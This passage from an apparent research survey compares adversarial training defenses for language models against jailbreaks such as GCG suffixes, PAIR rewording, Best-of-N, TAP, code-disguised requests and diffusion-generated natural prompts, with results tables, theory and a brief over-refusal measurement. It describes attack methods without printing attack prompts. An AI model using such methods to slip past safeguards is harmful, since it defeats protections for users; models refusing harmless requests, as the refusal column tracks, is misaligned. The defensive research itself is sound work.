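| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 39.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 13.0 |
| *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* | Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 12.2 |

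GCG's success rate fell by at least 80% in every row, while the drop in PAIR's ranged from zero to nearly 80%. The training therefore seems to protect dependably against suffixes like GCG's but not against rewording like PAIR's.

Some of the variation has nothing to do with the training. PAIR broke the same undefended Llama 3 more than twice as often in one study as in another, so the attackers or judges must have differed. Strong protection can also reflect damage to the model, because a model that answers ordinary requests poorly will also answer harmful ones poorly. The Mistral model in the last row originally won 91% of comparisons with an old OpenAI model on ordinary instructions, but only 16% after training.

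### Ordinary prompts that the training missed

Hu and colleagues explain the failures by separating two sources of error. One is that the attacker in training may miss the worst perturbation of a given request. The other is that the training requests may be a poor sample of what people write. The quantity that matters is the average worst-case loss over all natural requests,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

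where $q$ is the distribution of real text, but training minimizes the same loss over a few hundred or thousand fixed examples. A better attack inside each ball reduces the first error and does nothing about the second.

Researchers looked for requests that the training missed by giving a diffusion language model a harmful answer and having it fill in the prompt that might have come before. These prompts read like natural text, and generating them doesn't require the target model's gradients or replies.

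The table gives success rates in percent on Llama 3 8B over 100 requests. "Any" also counts plain requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
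| Diffusion prompts with perturbations | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

All the earlier defenses failed against the diffusion prompts, including MixAT, which had seemed to nearly solve the problem in its own evaluation. An attacker can evidently find gaps in a model's training by trying enough natural prompts, without adapting to the model's replies. Adapting is probably just a more efficient way to find those gaps.

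Hu and colleagues' own defense, in the last row, applies continuous adversarial training to 16 diffusion prompts per request. As with MixAT, neither the prompts nor the perturbations were enough alone. Training on the diffusion prompts without perturbations left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N, and training with perturbations on ordinary requests left it vulnerable to the diffusion prompts.

The number and quality of the prompts both mattered. Training on 16 prompts per request instead of one lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, instead of the 16 most effective, resulted in a rate of 61%, worse than with a single good prompt. However, the test favors this defense because it used the same method of generating prompts as the training, though on different requests. The study also includes no human attackers.

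Hu and colleagues prove that if the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation distance), then the loss they train on differs from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. This result supports the idea but gives little information about the real models, because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ and the logarithmic loss they use has no largest value.

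### A theory of why the perturbations help

The training balls contain almost no text except the original request, so it isn't obvious why continuous training should stop GCG. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* gives a proof for a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention.

The system does regression instead of language. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples, each a vector paired with a number, and it has to predict the number for a new vector. An embedding matrix $W$ first converts the vectors into embeddings, which the attacker can move by up to $\epsilon$ during training. At test time the attacker works on the original input and changes the last $M$ example vectors by up to $\rho$ each, much as a suffix changes the end of a prompt. The expected error under attack is then at most of the order of

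$$\left(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}$$

plus a constant. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, meaning the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the denominator larger and the bound lower. If all the singular values equaled $\sigma$ and stayed fixed, $\epsilon$ would have to reach $\sigma$ to halve the fraction.

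The proof assumes that the weights start in a particular symmetric arrangement and that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the input. It also replaces the training loss with an easier one that is never smaller. The constant doesn't shrink as $\epsilon$ grows. Training also determines the matrix $W$, so changing $\epsilon$ changes the singular values too. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error.

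A more serious problem is that the inputs in this system vary continuously. Changing an input vector by a distance $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, so training with radius $\epsilon$ covers every input change of length up to $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$. The paper argues that language models are similar because they also compute embeddings with a matrix, which they multiply by a one-hot vector. But replacing a token changes which entry of that vector is 1, and this always changes the vector by a distance of $\sqrt2$. In real models, the resulting change in the embedding is nearly always much larger than $\epsilon$. The theory therefore doesn't account for the discrete token changes that make the result surprising.

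The bound suggests that training could improve if it kept the singular values of the embedding matrix from being very large or very small. The researchers added a penalty on the variance of these values and tested it on six models. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% with ordinary continuous training to 15.6%, and PAIR's fell from 13.4% to 4.6%, with little loss of usefulness. On Vicuna, both attacks succeeded somewhat more often than without the penalty, but the model stayed far more useful.

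These gains are weak evidence for the theory. The new method also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 instead of 0.5, which alone could make a model more useful. Making the penalty five times stronger had no consistent effect on the results.

### Broadening what latent attacks elicit

If the problem is that training covers too few kinds of attack, perturbing the model's internal activations during training might also add variety. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that latent adversarial training usually pushes the model toward one fixed harmful answer. Real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of answer, such as role-play, program code or text in another language, and the model never practices refusing in those situations.

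Their attacker has no target answer. It learns a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ to add to the activations in an early layer, and measures the average change $c_k$ that each one causes in a later layer over a batch of harmful requests. It then maximizes the nuclear norm, or sum of singular values, of the matrix

$$C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$$

Maximizing the nuclear norm favors changes that are large and different from each other. Two changes of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones give 2. Because each $c_k$ is an average over requests, a direction also scores well only if it has a similar effect on many of them. After this optimization, different directions produced different behaviors, including role-play, code and answers in other languages. Training then teaches the model to refuse under all of these directions.

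The table gives average harm scores from 0 to 100 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which aren't comparable with success rates. The last column instead gives the percentage of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused. CodeChameleon disguises requests as code.

| Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Latent, fixed target | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
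| Diffusion prompts with perturbations | 4.0 | 12.7 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Latent, varied directions | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

The improvement on CodeChameleon is large, and it also appeared on Llama 3 and Mistral. Disguising a request as code also got past ordinary refusal training in Chua's experiments, so earlier methods had left this weakness mostly open. The lower refusal rate is harder to interpret because the training data included other requests from the same over-refusal benchmark, and it isn't clear whether the competing methods had them too.

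Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the directions rather than their number, because training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512. Both did better than training with a single direction aimed at a fixed answer. But they didn't test 64 similar directions, so the gains may come from using more than one direction rather than from variety.

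The new method helped least where continuous training had been weakest. On Qwen, it lowered TAP's score by only about one point compared with diffusion prompts. TAP remained the most effective of the seven attacks against the new method on both Qwen and Mistral.
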